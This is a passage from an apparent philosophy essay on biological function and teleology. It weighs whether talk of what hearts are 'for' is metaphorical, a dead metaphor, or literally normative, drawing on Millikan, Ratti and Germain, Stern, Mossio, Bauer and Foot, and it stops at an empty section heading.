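Kant would not assert the fourth step, because he argues only that we can know a limited amount about purposes in nature. Almost everyone else in the debate, including Millikan, accepts the second premise. The third may need qualifying for animals that have wants of their own, but plants and bacteria presumably have none. So the argument depends mostly on the first premise, whose truth depends on what "supposed to" means.

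If "supposed to" expresses a prescriptive norm, the first premise is plausible. Nobody ought to help a virus into a cell, and if somebody ought to help a failing heart, this seems to be because of the patient. But the argument then shows only that hearts are under no prescription. That would make function ascriptions metaphors only if they stated prescriptions, and Millikan denies that they do. If "supposed to" means only that things of a kind can fail to meet a standard, the first premise is false, because a history of selection can set such a standard without a mind. So the argument is a much bigger problem for realists such as Bauer, who hold that a function is what a thing ought to do, than for the descriptive view.

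Critics might defend the first premise by pointing to where function talk came from. Physiologists ascribed functions to organs long before Darwin, when many people believed that God had designed organisms, and continued in much the same way after him. Ratti and Germain, in *A Relic of Design*, conclude that physiologists still study organisms as if someone had engineered them. Neander replies that if this was ever a metaphor, it is now a dead one. Kertész (2023), in *On the Status of Teleological Discourse*, explains the habit differently, suggesting that purposive thinking evolved to track self-maintaining systems such as organisms, and that we apply it too widely because doing so does us little harm. This is speculative, but it shows that people could be wrong to think rain has a purpose without being wrong to think hearts do.

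A subtler objection is that the etiological theory itself relies on the metaphor. Christensen and Bickhard, in *Function as Design versus Function as Usefulness*, argue that the theory treats natural selection as a virtual designer, with selective forces in place of a designer's intentions, and that this makes biological organisation "quasi-mentalistic". That may fairly describe how some people introduce the theory, but we can check whether a deaf ear meets each condition in Millikan's definition without imagining a designer.

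### Keeping the metaphor as a guide

Even if the critics are right that function ascriptions to organisms are figurative, biologists might still want to keep them. When asked how he had come to think that blood circulates, William Harvey reportedly answered that he had wondered why there were valves in the veins. A valve in a pipe lets fluid through in only one direction, so anyone who thinks of veins as plumbing will soon ask why blood should need to flow one way.

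As Ratti and Germain explain, Paul Griffiths distinguishes two ways this "artifact thinking" can help. Biologists can work backwards from a trait to the problem it might have solved, as an engineer might take apart a rival's machine. They can also start from a problem in an animal's surroundings and predict what sort of trait would solve it. Both methods produce hypotheses that biologists then have to test.

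The philosopher Tim Lewens examined the comparison at length in his 2004 book *Organisms and Artifacts*. According to Ratti and Germain, he thinks the illusion of design lets us divide an organism into traits with specific functions, but he warns that it can mislead us. A kettle's designer decides which part heats the water and which switches off the current, and can then improve each part separately. Selection acts on whole organisms, so we have less reason to expect each part to have a job of its own. Lewens says we should really call all traits "highly multifunctional".

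The model can also lead people to ask questions that have no good answer. Ruse says that the nineteenth-century scholar William Whewell, who believed in a designer, struggled to explain the nipples of male animals, which have no apparent use. Anatomists had also noticed that human arms, horses' forelegs, birds' wings and porpoises' flippers share the same arrangement of bones, despite their very different uses. An engineer would have no obvious reason to build digging, flying and swimming machines on one plan. Darwin explained the similarity by common ancestry. Biologists who keep the metaphor therefore have to know when to drop it, and *¿Hay diseño en la naturaleza? (2026)* draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that teachers should train students to monitor their own intuitions about purpose.

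If the metaphor is useful, something about organisms must make it so. In a passage from 2003 that Ratti and Germain quote, Ruse says that natural selection produces artefact-like features because "if they were not artifact-like they would not work". That seems right, but it makes the metaphor less necessary. If valves in veins exist because they helped earlier animals by keeping blood moving one way, that is a literal truth, and "the valves are for keeping blood moving one way" could be a report of it. So the metaphor's success gives some support to the view that function ascriptions are not metaphors.

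### Dropping the word

Ratti and Germain, whose paper appeared in *Biology & Philosophy* in 2022, would prefer biologists to stop talking about functions, or at least to treat the word openly as a figure of speech. They follow Arno Wouters in separating four things that biologists may mean by it:

- an activity, or what a part does or can do;
- a biological role, which is Cummins's causal-role function;
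- a biological advantage, or how useful a trait is compared with an alternative;
- a selected effect.

They think that all four notions are useful, and that we should call none of them a function.

Their best evidence that the word "function" causes trouble is the dispute over ENCODE, a project to catalogue the parts of the human genome that regulate genes. In 2012, its researchers reported that potential "functional elements" covered 80.4 per cent of the genome. Newspapers announced that most of our supposed junk DNA was functional, and several biologists protested. The project had looked for biochemical signs that a stretch of DNA might affect the activity of genes. Many of its critics took "function" to mean a selected effect, and most estimates of how much of the genome selection has preserved are around 8 or 9 per cent. The two figures measure different things, but they seemed to conflict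 because both sides used the same word.

Ratti and Germain also show that a good explanation can do without the word "function". Nearly everyone of European descent has a variant of the gene SLC24A5 that lightens the skin. It probably spread because people with paler skin could make more vitamin D from the limited sunlight at high latitudes. If we add that the gene's function is to help make vitamin D, we seem to imply, falsely, that the gene exists for that purpose and that something is wrong with people who have a different variant.

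Biologists could probably give up the word "function" easily. Allen and Bekoff observe that explicit statements of the form "the function of X is Y" are fairly rare in reports of empirical research. The title of one article on ants asks what the function of their encounters is, but the article never gives an answer. But biologists also ascribe functions without using the word, as in a textbook's suggestion that gulls "remove white eggshells to protect their young", where the word "to" ascribes the function. A biologist who wanted to avoid this would have to write, at greater length but more clearly, that removing eggshells protects the chicks and, if they believe it, that selection favoured the habit for this reason.

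Weber thinks biologists would lose a useful way to generalise without function talk. Feathers and fur differ in structure, but both can have the function of keeping an animal warm. He compares "function" with "cause", which covers pushing, scraping and shattering, although these may have nothing else in common. Ratti and Germain reply that we can instead say that feathers and fur have similar biological roles or advantages. This seems adequate, but it doesn't show that function ascriptions are false, just as replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" everywhere wouldn't show that there are no bachelors.

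Malfunction is harder to replace. We could say that a ruined heart can't do what selection favoured earlier hearts for doing. Ratti and Germain allow this because they keep the notion of a selected effect, so the descriptive norm remains even if the word "function" does not. But they also describe a mutation that slightly raises the risk of disease in old age, when selection has little influence. Physiologists would call this a loss of function, although selection never favoured the gene for preventing the disease. Conversely, flat feet may once have given men a selective advantage by exempting them from military service, but no physiologist would call that exemption a function of flat feet.

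Ratti and Germain use these cases to show that physiologists don't ascribe functions by looking at selection. They explain the physiologists' verdict on the mutation by saying that the gene "clearly is normally contributing to the wellbeing of the organism". But none of their four notions includes wellbeing, so physiologists who gave up the word "function" would still need some other standard to say that the mutation had made things worse. In this case the standard seems to be health in old age, which we value but selection has hardly favoured. Searle may therefore be right about some of the functions physiologists ascribe, even if he is wrong about the heart.

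## Did function words begin as metaphors and acquire a literal meaning?

Someone who thinks hearts really are for pumping can accept that function talk started as a metaphor but argue that the metaphor died long ago. People may once have spoken of the heart as though somebody had made it, but biologists have used function words for so long, and with so little thought of a maker, that the words may now have a literal meaning. If so, "the heart is for pumping blood" is no more figurative than "the Thames has a mouth".

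### How a metaphor dies

When someone first called the place where a river meets the sea its mouth, hearers had to compare the river with an animal and work out which likeness the speaker meant, presumably that each has an opening at one end. Bowdle and Gentner, in *The Career of Metaphor* (2005), describe how, as speakers repeat a comparison like this, the pattern that the two things share becomes a category and the old word becomes its name. Hearers can then put the next river's opening in that category without thinking about animals. Later generations may stop seeing any connection between the two meanings, or forget the older one. Most people who call a film a blockbuster don't know that the word used to mean a bomb that could demolish a city block.

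The anthropologist's word "culture" is a scientific example. Bowdle and Gentner trace it to an older sense about growing things, as in the culture of vines or bacteria. A student can learn both the anthropological and the microbiological meanings without noticing that they are related. The metaphor is easier to notice in "a gene is a blueprint". "Blueprint" now also means anything that provides a plan, but most of us can still connect that meaning to the architect's drawing.

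Histories like these are easy to make up. Stern (2007), in *The Life and Death of a Metaphor, or the Metaphysics of Metaphor*, lists the mouth of a river among the stock examples of dead metaphor, but warns against guessing at etymologies. The "tattered weed" in Shakespeare's second sonnet is a garment, though most readers think the phrase compares a worn garment to a wild plant. "Weed" was an ordinary word for a garment, and it comes from a different Old English word than the plant's name does. The phrase "a fork in the road" probably didn't come from cutlery either, since "fork" already meant something that branches.

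Stern therefore asks what makes an expression dead now, whatever its history, and answers that a metaphor is alive to the extent that its interpretation depends on the particular context. When Romeo says that Juliet is the sun, he means roughly that his life revolves around her, but the same words about Achilles could mean that he is a raging force of nature. The "mouth" of a river is a dead metaphor because the word means the same thing for every river. Frequent use doesn't kill a metaphor, since people have been repeating "Juliet is the sun" for centuries and it is still alive. A dictionary entry doesn't make a metaphor dead either, because the lexicographer must have had some other reason for including it.

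Live metaphors also lead to further metaphors. Stern thinks that when "he was burned up" was still a live metaphor for anger, people would have gone on to say that an angry man had fire in his eyes or smoke coming out of his ears. "The mouth of the Thames" is no longer a live metaphor, and people don't extend it by talking about the river's teeth.

Bowdle and Gentner suggest that we can also recognise a dead metaphor because it sounds wrong with "like". We can say that science is like a glacier, meaning that it advances slowly but steadily. But "*Star Wars* was like a blockbuster" is misleading, because the film was a blockbuster.

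### The argument from usage

Nobody seems to have set out the dead-metaphor response to the critics in full, so what follows is a reconstruction:

1. People first used words such as "function", "for" and "supposed to" about what they themselves made and did, and then applied them to organisms as metaphors.
2. Biologists came to apply these words under stable conditions that don't mention a mind.
3. If speakers apply an expression under stable conditions, and no longer need its older use to understand it, those conditions give its literal meaning.
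4. The heart meets the conditions for being supposed to pump blood.
5. So "the heart is supposed to pump blood" is literally true.

Cummins comes close to the first two steps in a footnote that Allen and Bekoff quote. He suggests that people may have first spoken of functions with the intentions of designers and users in mind, but that scientists' functional analyses no longer refer to intentions.

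The claim that function talk began as a metaphor may well be wrong. Plato meant his divine craftsman literally, as did a creationist who said that God made hearts to pump blood. Aristotle also meant his claims about purposes literally, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he took an animal's goals to be inherent in the animal. The ancient physician Galen explained each part of the body by what it does for the activities of the whole. If modern biologists inherited their function talk from writers like these, it may never have been a metaphor.

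This doesn't weaken the response much. If "function" once implied a maker but no longer does, a biologist who uses the word today doesn't imply one, whether earlier speakers believed in a maker or only pretended to. So the argument doesn't need its first step, and it depends much more on whether biologists have stable conditions for applying the word.

It also depends on a difference between literal and figurative meaning. Words change meaning slightly from one occasion to the next even when we use them literally, and some theorists have concluded that the distinction is useless for explaining communication. *Literal and metaphorical meaning* (2022) accepts that such shifts are everywhere but argues that the distinction still matters for metaphor. The function debate seems to need the distinction too, since without it the critics couldn't say what is wrong with function talk.

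### "Function" and "design"

"Function" seems to be a dead metaphor, because adding "like" changes the meaning. "Pumping blood is like a function of the heart" suggests that pumping isn't really one of the heart's functions, which physiologists don't believe. In contrast, "natural selection is like a designer" sounds fine, and many biologists would prefer it to the version without "like".

Statements that were never metaphors can also sound odd with "like", as in "The heart is like an organ", so at best the test shows that an expression is literal now. Speakers' preferences between the two forms also don't fully match the theory's predictions. In *Processing metaphor*, Dulcinati, Mazzarella and colleagues examined whether people prefer the form without "like" for familiar and conventional metaphors, and found no clear effect of conventionality.

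Stern's test gives a more mixed result. A biologist who says that the heart's function is to pump blood doesn't go on to ask who ordered it. Yet the same biologist may talk about design flaws, or about the problem that a valve solves. Stern points out that metaphors that look dead on their own can come back to life when we see them alongside related ones, and some terms related to "function" are still live metaphors. Schwartz (2004), in *An Alternative to Conceptual Analysis in the Function Debate*, thinks that a metaphorical idea of design still "lurks" behind the biological notion of function.

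Some authors distinguish function from design. The psychiatrist John Bowlby wrote that a system's function is the consequence that it "appears as though designed to achieve". Here only the design is figurative, and the function may be real. Allen and Bekoff used to think that design without a designer could at best be a metaphor, but later gave "natural design" a literal meaning as well. On their definition, a trait is designed for something if that is one of its functions and selection has progressively modified its structure to do it better. Scratching fleas is a function of a dog's paws, but the paws are designed for it only if they are specially adapted for it.

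If Allen and Bekoff are right, "design" can be a live metaphor for one biologist and a literal term for another. The same seems likely for "function". Whether a metaphor is dead depends on the speaker, and Bowdle and Gentner accept that a metaphor can be more conventional for some people than for others.

### Answering in a hurry

Psychologists have found that educated adults accept more false statements about purposes in nature when they have to answer quickly. If even scientists do this, perhaps the old idea of a maker still influences their judgments, despite their official opinions.

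In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Kelemen and colleagues asked professional scientists to judge whether explanations were true or false. Some had about three seconds per statement and others had no time limit. Experiments of this kind mix test statements, such as "the Earth has a moon in order to control the tides", with control statements that are plainly true or plainly false. The idea is that people with no time to reflect will give the answer that comes naturally to them.

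The hurried scientists accepted more of the unwarranted statements. The hurried and unhurried groups differed by 14 percentage points on the test statements and only 3 on the controls. Rottman (2017) reports that time pressure had this effect on college students, on physicists, chemists and geologists, and on humanities professors. In a similar experiment with adults in China, the groups differed by 14 points on the test statements and 6 on the controls.

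These results are less clear than they look. People under time pressure may simply say "true" more often, which would make them accept more false statements of every kind. It wouldn't make them get the true controls wrong, so averaging over all the controls would partly hide this bias. A better comparison would use only false controls, such as "houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark". Researchers also usually exclude participants who miss too many deadlines, and only the hurried group has deadlines, so the people who remain in the two groups may differ in how readily they stop to think.

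Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that function talk in biology is a live metaphor. Someone who judges it *true* that the Earth has a moon in order to control the tides takes the statement literally and is mistaken, much as Nissen thinks biologists are when they say what an ant's behaviour is for. If purposes come to mind this easily, there is also some reason to doubt that people first had the idea of a tool's purpose and then extended it to nature by metaphor. They may have seen purposes in both from the beginning.

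The scientists in the American study were not biologists, and psychologists who use these tests generally count "birds have wings in order to fly" as a legitimate explanation. So we can learn little from the experiments about biologists or their claims about function. The results do suggest that our first reaction to a claim about purpose is a poor guide to whether it is true. But biologists base the claim that stripes deter flies on evidence about zebras and flies, which gives them an answer to a critic who says that function ascriptions too only seem true because we are prone to see purposes.

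### What did Harvey mean?

If function words have a literal meaning, we should be able to say what it is. Neander looks for it by what she calls conceptual analysis. As Schwartz explains, she wants to describe the criteria biologists have in mind, perhaps only implicitly, when they apply the word "function". Millikan's theoretical definition, by contrast, is supposed to hold whatever biologists have in mind.

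Neander's approach fits the dead-metaphor response well, because she looks for a word's meaning in how people use it. But Harvey knew nothing of natural selection. Neander replies that she is describing present usage, but she still has to explain why we say that Harvey discovered something modern physiologists still believe, when he and they seem to apply the word "function" by different criteria.

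She could say that pumping meets Harvey's criteria as well as ours. That depends on what his criteria were. If he thought a part's function was what God intended it to do, then on a modern view his claim was false. But according to the encyclopedia, he never claimed to have found the final cause of the circulation, and he used mechanical comparisons, such as likening the expanding arteries to an inflating glove. On this reading, he established something close to a causal-role function, the heart's contribution to moving the blood, which requires neither God nor natural selection. Historians disagree about this, and some think Aristotle's ideas about purpose still strongly influenced Harvey.

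Millikan doesn't have to settle what Harvey had in mind. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the word we translate as "gold" already referred to the element with atomic number 79 when Archimedes used it, although nobody then knew about atomic numbers. In the same way, Harvey's word could have referred to selected effects two centuries before Darwin was born. If so, "the heart's function is to pump blood" was already literally true when Harvey said it, and the dead-metaphor response is hardly needed.

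The comparison with gold may go too far. Chemists found that samples of gold have the same kind of atom, which explains why they look and behave alike. It is less clear that everything biologists call a function has a single nature to be discovered. Schwartz doubts that it does, and believes that Millikan would not claim it either.

Schwartz's best example is the rear flippers of sea turtles. Turtles use them to steer and propel themselves, and selection has certainly shaped them for swimming. Females also use them to dig holes for their eggs. But if turtles never differed heritably in how well their flippers dug, selection cannot have favoured the flippers for digging. On a strict selection theory, digging is then only a causal-role function, and a flipper that could swim but not dig would not be malfunctioning.

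Millikan found this unacceptable in 1993 and extended her definition to include digging. Critics replied that, under the extended definition, bringing a flying fish back to the water might also count as a function of its weight, and by 1999 she had dropped the extension. Schwartz searched the biological literature for cases that would decide the question and found none. He expects that biologists would disagree about whether the flipper is defective, and that most would lose patience with the question.

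This is a problem for the claim that biologists apply function words under stable conditions, but not for every function ascription. Nobody can say exactly where a river's mouth ends and the sea begins, but the river still has a mouth. Pumping is a function of the heart whether we define functions by selection or by contribution to survival. The two definitions differ over flippers because biologists have never had to choose between them.

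Schwartz concludes that we should stop looking for a meaning that "function" already has. Like the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and W. V. O. Quine, he recommends explication, which means replacing a troublesome term with a clear one that serves the same useful purposes. In Quine's words, "we supply lacks". Biologists may still use "function" loosely, and even metaphorically, but a biologist who wants a function claim taken literally should be willing to adopt a precise definition and give evidence that the part meets it.

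Harvey's case is no objection to this approach, because the definition doesn't report what he or anyone else meant. But the approach gives up part of the dead-metaphor response. It implies only that biologists can give function words a single literal meaning when they need to, not that the words have already acquired one. This still answers someone who says that function claims about organisms can never be more than metaphors.

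### Translation or replacement

*Biological Teleology, Reductionism, and Verbal Disputes* quotes Michael Ruse's 1973 objection that this kind of answer changes the subject. For Ruse, explaining eyes by their function of seeing means explaining a cause by its effect. We can say instead that earlier eyes helped earlier animals to survive. That is a good explanation, but it replaces the original with one that is not about purposes, so "the teleology itself cannot be translated away".

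The paper replies that selection theorists explain eyes by the seeing that past eyes did, not by an effect that comes later. It adds that it is hard to know what "translating away" the teleology could mean, except giving an acceptable statement in other terms that preserves truth and meaning.

That seems right about causes but too quick about meaning. Harvey would have accepted that the heart is for pumping blood, but he might have been baffled by the suggestion that natural selection had favoured earlier hearts because they pumped it. So Ruse is right that the modern statement replaces Harvey's rather than translating it.

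But scientists often replace a definition without changing the subject. Schwartz uses an example from Putnam. Physicists originally defined kinetic energy as half the mass times the square of the velocity. Relativity theory showed that this equation is not strictly correct, so physicists gave it up, but they kept the term and did not conclude that kinetic energy doesn't exist. Biologists can likewise drop the idea of a maker and go on talking about functions, as long as enough of what they used to say remains true.

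Whether evolved organisms literally have purposes may depend partly on how we choose to define "purpose". *Biological Teleology, Reductionism, and Verbal Disputes* argues that the dispute is mostly verbal. People who insist that a purpose must involve a mind, or a goal that is a basic feature of nature, will say that the selection theory abolishes purposes, while people with a less demanding definition will say that it explains them. Ernst Mayr and the biologist Colin Pittendrigh tried to avoid the quarrel by keeping "teleology" for the demanding notion and using a new word, "teleonomy", for the kind of purpose that biologists can accept.

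The two sides may agree about hearts, ancestors and selection, and differ only about what to call a purpose. But whether a function implies that something ought to happen is more than a question about labels, because it affects what we can conclude from saying that something has a function.

### What a river's mouth does not do

If you know that a river has a mouth, you can infer that it has an opening through which water flows, but not that it eats. Many of the inferences that used to go with the word "mouth" no longer hold when it is applied to rivers. Critics of function norms can therefore grant the whole dead-metaphor response and still say that "supposed to" has likewise lost its normative meaning.

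Cummins's theory shows that this is possible, since it keeps the word "function" but drops the inference to malfunction. So we have to look at the inferences separately.

Suppose a night watchman is supposed to check the doors at midnight. If he falls asleep, we can infer that something has gone wrong. If he writes in the log that the doors are locked when they are open, he has made an error. We can normally also infer that he has a reason to check the doors, that he ought to do so, and that his employer may blame him if he doesn't.

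If we define functions by selection, we can still infer that a heart that fails to perform its function is malfunctioning, even though the heart, unlike the watchman, never agreed to do anything. But not every literal meaning of "function" allows this inference, because the definition has to depend on more than what the heart can do now.

If a part's function is to produce signals that match the world, we can also still infer that a mismatch is an error, as when part of a frog signals an insect in response to a pellet. Teleosemantic theories need this inference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the functions they use are "in some sense both normative and teleological". But that sense is thin, because we can't blame the frog for the error.

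We can infer what a watchman ought to do from his function, but we can't do the same for a heart. A watchman ought to check the doors because he took the job and people rely on him, but a heart has taken no job, and any reason to repair it comes from the patient.

However, "supposed to" may never have implied a duty in biology. The phrase lost much of its meaning if biologists borrowed it from talk about people's duties, but much less if they borrowed it from talk about tools. A kettle that won't boil water is faulty, but it never had a duty to boil it. Asking what a heart is for is much more like asking what a kettle is for than asking what a watchman has promised. Unlike kettles, hearts have no maker, and the selection theory puts a history of selection in the maker's place.

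Darwin's word "selection" has changed in a similar way. Pigeon breeders select birds by choosing which ones to breed from. Nature doesn't choose, and biologists don't imply that it does when they say that selection favoured striped zebras. They mean that stripes affected how many offspring zebras left. The sentence is literally true in this sense, although "selection" has lost the element of choice it had for breeders.

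So the dead-metaphor response helps Millikan more than it helps Bauer, who thinks that a function is what a thing *ought* to do. If words get their literal meaning from the conditions under which biologists apply them, that meaning can include only what affects how biologists use them. Evidence about ancestors and about what a part contributes to the body does affect their usage, but no biologist checks whether a heart has a reason to pump before saying that pumping is its function.

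Physiologists may be an exception where values are concerned. If they call a mutation a loss of function partly because it harms people in old age, then harm is one of their criteria for "malfunction", and the word as they use it may be literally evaluative. This would partly support Bauer's view. But the mutation is bad because it harms the person.

The lost inferences can also come back. Garson, in *Ageing and the Goal of Evolution*, discusses a persistent metaphor in writing about why organisms age, in which nature has a goal, such as the perpetuation of the species, and each organism has a job, which is to breed and, in some species, to raise its young. Organisms that can no longer reproduce then seem invisible to evolution, or even dispensable. Nothing in Neander's or Millikan's definition supports this. Selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, but it doesn't follow that the animal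 has a job, still less that it has outlived its purpose when it stops breeding. Anyone who draws that conclusion is still using the metaphor and thinking of the animal as an employee due to retire.

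## Do living things have norms of their own?

A knife is for cutting because people make and use it for that. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, calls this extrinsic purpose and contrasts it with the intrinsic purpose that organisms seem to have. Organisms grow, repair themselves and reproduce through their own activity, whether or not anyone wants them to. So a heart that can't pump may fall short of a standard that belongs to the animal itself, not just one set by a maker or the animal's ancestors. Several theories place such a standard in nature but differ on what grounds it, and it is not obvious that an "ought" follows from any of them.

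### What is good for a woodpecker

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, argues against the view that a system has a goal if it tends to reach or maintain some state. A pendulum tends to end up hanging straight down however we push it, but it has no goal, unlike a woodpecker hunting for grubs. Bedau thinks the difference is one of value, because grubs are good for the woodpecker but nothing is good for a pendulum. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, mention another of Bedau's objections, that this view can count an animal's dysfunctional behaviour as functional. For example, someone with an addiction may overcome many obstacles to get a drug that is ruining their health.

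Bedau (1991), in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, raises a similar problem for theories that base functions on natural selection. He imagines a lifeless world in which some crystals multiply faster than others because of features they pass on. Natural selection takes place there, but Bedau thinks nothing in that world has a function. A selection theorist could reply that the crystals' features do have functions, and that this sounds odd only because we rarely come across selection outside living things. Still, the example suggests that we normally expect a function to benefit something.

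On Bedau's view, then, to say that something has a function is partly to evaluate it, and the evaluation rests on what is good for the organism. But what makes grubs good for a woodpecker? If they are good because they keep it alive, William James would ask why survival is good and not merely something that happens. If they are good because woodpeckers suffer when they are hungry, the account doesn't cover oak trees, which presumably don't suffer but whose leaves still seem to have a function.

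It also doesn't follow that anyone ought to help the woodpecker, since the grub it eats is an organism too, and being eaten is bad for the grub.

### Goals without goodness

Tugby, in *Teleology*, also thinks that functions depend on goals, but does not explain goals by what is good. On this theory, many goals depend on powers, which are capacities that a thing has now, such as a knife's power to cut, even if it never uses them. A power is directed at an outcome that may never happen, so the future doesn't have to affect the present. Tugby takes this directedness to be a real feature of the world that we can't reduce to anything else.

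Something can cause effects that it is not directed at. A bear's DNA makes it large and furry, which in turn makes it a good mascot for a football team. Tugby quotes the philosopher Edward Feser, who says the DNA is directed at making the bear large and furry but not at making it a good mascot.

However, a thing can be directed at an outcome without being supposed to reach it. Salt has the power to dissolve in water. If all powers are directed at their exercise, as some followers of Aristotle believe, then salt in a dry jar is directed at dissolving. But nothing is wrong with the salt if it stays dry. Tugby wants a theory of function to allow for malfunction, but deliberately leaves open whether saying that something has a function implies a value judgement. So even if powers show that there are goals in nature, we need something else to show that anything ought to reach them.

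### From the heart back to the heart

Defenders of the organisational account look for norms in the way living things keep themselves going. Mossio and colleagues begin with a simpler case, a candle flame. Burning produces heat, which keeps the temperature high enough for more burning, turns wax into vapour and draws in fresh air. The flame therefore helps maintain the conditions it needs. They call this kind of circular dependence "closure".

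A flame's parts have no functions, however, because they all contribute to its upkeep in the same way, by together producing the flame. An organism makes distinct parts that contribute in different ways. In a cell, for instance, the membrane keeps substances at the right concentration, while DNA serves as a template for proteins. On this account, a trait *T* has a function in a system *S* just in case:

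- *T* contributes to maintaining the organisation of *S*;
- that organisation helps to produce and maintain *T*;
- *S* produces different parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets these conditions as follows:

1. The heart contracts and pushes blood around the body.
2. The blood carries oxygen and nutrients to the organs and takes waste away.
3. The organs stay alive and do their own work. The lungs, for example, supply the blood with more oxygen.
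4. Some of this blood reaches the heart's own muscle, which needs oxygen to contract again.

The heart's pumping helps explain why the heart is still there, and we don't have to mention its ancestors. Food and oxygen also help maintain the animal, but they are merely useful to it, because the animal doesn't produce them.

Surprisingly, Mossio and colleagues accept that making a noise may be a function of the heart if doctors use the noise to keep patients alive, and that holding up glasses may be a function of the nose. They call these secondary functions. A part's primary function is what it contributes to the most basic way in which organisms of that class maintain themselves. This ranking preserves some of the usual distinction between functions and lucky benefits, but it still allows such benefits to count as functions.

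Garson's *Against Organizational Functions* (2017) argues that theories of this kind ascribe functions too liberally. Dong and Piccinini's *Rethinking Biological Functions* gives an example, for another purpose, that shows why one might think so. Someone with a headache goes out to buy painkillers, and while they are at the pharmacy a bomb destroys their office. The headache saved their life, so their tendency to get headaches helped maintain the body that maintains that tendency. Dong and Piccinini exclude this case by requiring that a function contribute regularly to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. But Mossio and colleagues say that how often a part contributes doesn't matter, so it is hard to see how they could exclude it.

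Mossio and colleagues find a norm in the fact that a living system "must" behave in certain ways or cease to exist. That condition alone doesn't explain why blindness is a malfunction, because blind people survive although their eyes don't work. Mossio and colleagues explain that a person who goes blind has to maintain themselves in another way, for instance by finding their way around differently. But a tadpole also changes its way of life when it loses its tail, and nothing has gone wrong with the tadpole. To call only the first change a malfunction, we need to know how creatures of that class are supposed to live at that stage, and we can't learn this from the fact that both creatures go on maintaining themselves.

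### What is a donkey's semen for?

Some traits do nothing to maintain the animal that has them. Adult greylag geese make calls that stop their young from trying to fly too soon, which helps the young but not the adults. Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, argue that traits like these force the organisational account to rely on history. With a donkey's semen as the example, the argument runs roughly as follows:

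1. The semen doesn't help to maintain the donkey that produces it, so it has no function within that donkey.
2. It can therefore have a function only within some larger system that it helps to maintain, made up of parents and their offspring.
3. That system produces this semen because earlier semen fertilised eggs.
4. So this semen has its function because of what earlier semen did, which is what an etiological theory says.

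The second step is the solution Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) themselves proposed. Artiga and Martínez then extend the argument to hearts. Earlier donkeys' hearts also helped to keep the lineage going, and without that help there would be no donkey hearts today. If this kind of history gives semen its function, they see no good reason it shouldn't give hearts theirs.

One of organisational theorists' main complaints about selection theories is that a function based on history gives us no information about what a part does now. If Artiga and Martínez are right, the same complaint applies to the organisational account.

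Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, reply that closure is not a sequence of events. The heart keeps the lungs going, and a moment later the lungs keep the heart going. We see a circle rather than a chain only if we treat the later heart as the same heart and ignore the time in between. They think we can do the same across generations, by treating parents and offspring as one organisation that depends on semen and produces it. On this description, semen can have its function even if no semen has done anything in the past, and a trait could have a function that it performs only once in the history of life.

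This reply works better for hearts than for semen. A heart's earlier pumping has kept that same heart alive, but a donkey's semen never keeps itself in existence. At best, it leads to another donkey that makes more. Artiga and Martínez say the account would have to treat the semen of many generations as numerically the same semen, which they call outlandish. Mossio and Saborido answer that it doesn't matter for functions whether we count one thing or many things of one type. But leaving time out of the description doesn't change the explanation, which is that this semen exists because of what earlier semen did, not because of anything it will do itself.

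So Artiga and Martínez seem right about semen. Their argument about hearts is weaker, because a heart helps to maintain itself now. An organisational theorist could say that hearts and semen have functions in two different senses, although Saborido and colleagues hoped to avoid this. Even if the organisational account is etiological, it is not Millikan's theory, because it doesn't require a trait to have spread by outcompeting a rival.

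### Norms that correct mistakes

Bauer doubts that a history of selection is enough to create a norm, because it is unclear what such a norm would do. When people follow a rule, it affects their behaviour, since someone who notices that they have broken it may change course. But a standard of survival seems to have no effect on which lineages die out.

Bauer proposes that a genuine norm exists only where something corrects departures from it in a targeted way. A norm is merely "ersatz" if nothing corrects departures, if the correction is random, or if it happened only in the past. This explains why an average is not a genuine norm, since nothing makes a very tall woman shorter.

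DNA copying seems to be a good example of a norm in Bauer's sense. When the enzyme that copies a strand adds the wrong building block, it can often remove that block and try again. Because the cell has machinery that reverses certain errors when they occur, correct copying is more than what usually happens or what happened in the past.

Hearts are a harder case because an adult human heart replaces very little of the muscle it loses in a heart attack and forms a scar instead. If only repair within the body counted, a ruined heart might not violate any norm. But Bauer looks for norms in lineages and societies as well as in individuals, and natural selection tends to remove genes that cause bad hearts early in life. This correction may not be targeted, because selection removes anything that reduces fitness enough, whatever the cause.

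Bauer's criterion identifies a real difference, which Millikan's definition ignores, between standards that affect what happens now and standards that don't. But the fact that something corrects its errors doesn't give anyone a reason to help it. Coronaviruses have an enzyme that removes some of the errors they make when copying their genes, so on this criterion there is presumably a genuine norm for copying the genes correctly. That norm gives us no more reason to help the virus than the function of its spike does.

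### A good wolf and a good person

Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson tried to connect biological norms to human ethics. Thompson drew attention to statements about how a kind of creature lives, such as "the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies". That statement can be true even if most mayflies die before breeding, so it isn't a statistical claim. Foot and Thompson held that such statements describe a life form, and that an individual is defective if it departs from its life form in a relevant way.

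In her 2001 book *Natural Goodness*, Foot compares a wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt to an animal with a physical defect. Wolves live by hunting together, so there is something wrong with a wolf that doesn't join in. Similarly, human beings need to be able to rely on one another, so there is something wrong with a person who doesn't keep promises. An "ought" is supposed to follow from such defects, at least for creatures like us who can act for reasons.

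Critics object that evolution may not support the morality Foot wants. Selection could have favoured people who broke promises whenever they could get away with it, in which case justice would not be part of what human beings evolved to do. Foot's defenders reply that natural goodness concerns what it is for a creature of some kind to flourish, and has nothing to do with adaptation. This answers the objection but raises another problem, because people characteristically wage wars as well as keep promises. If only keeping promises is part of human flourishing, we seem to need some idea of what is good for people before we can describe their life form correctly.

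Foot also doesn't think we ought to do whatever our life form involves. She regards being unable to have children as a defect in a human being, but she doesn't think choosing not to have them is necessarily bad, because the human good differs from that of plants and animals. So the fact that humans reproduce doesn't settle whether a particular person should have children. They have to weigh it against their other reasons, which the wolf can't do. We may call it a bad wolf for not hunting, but it would be absurd to blame it.

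### Swampman's heart

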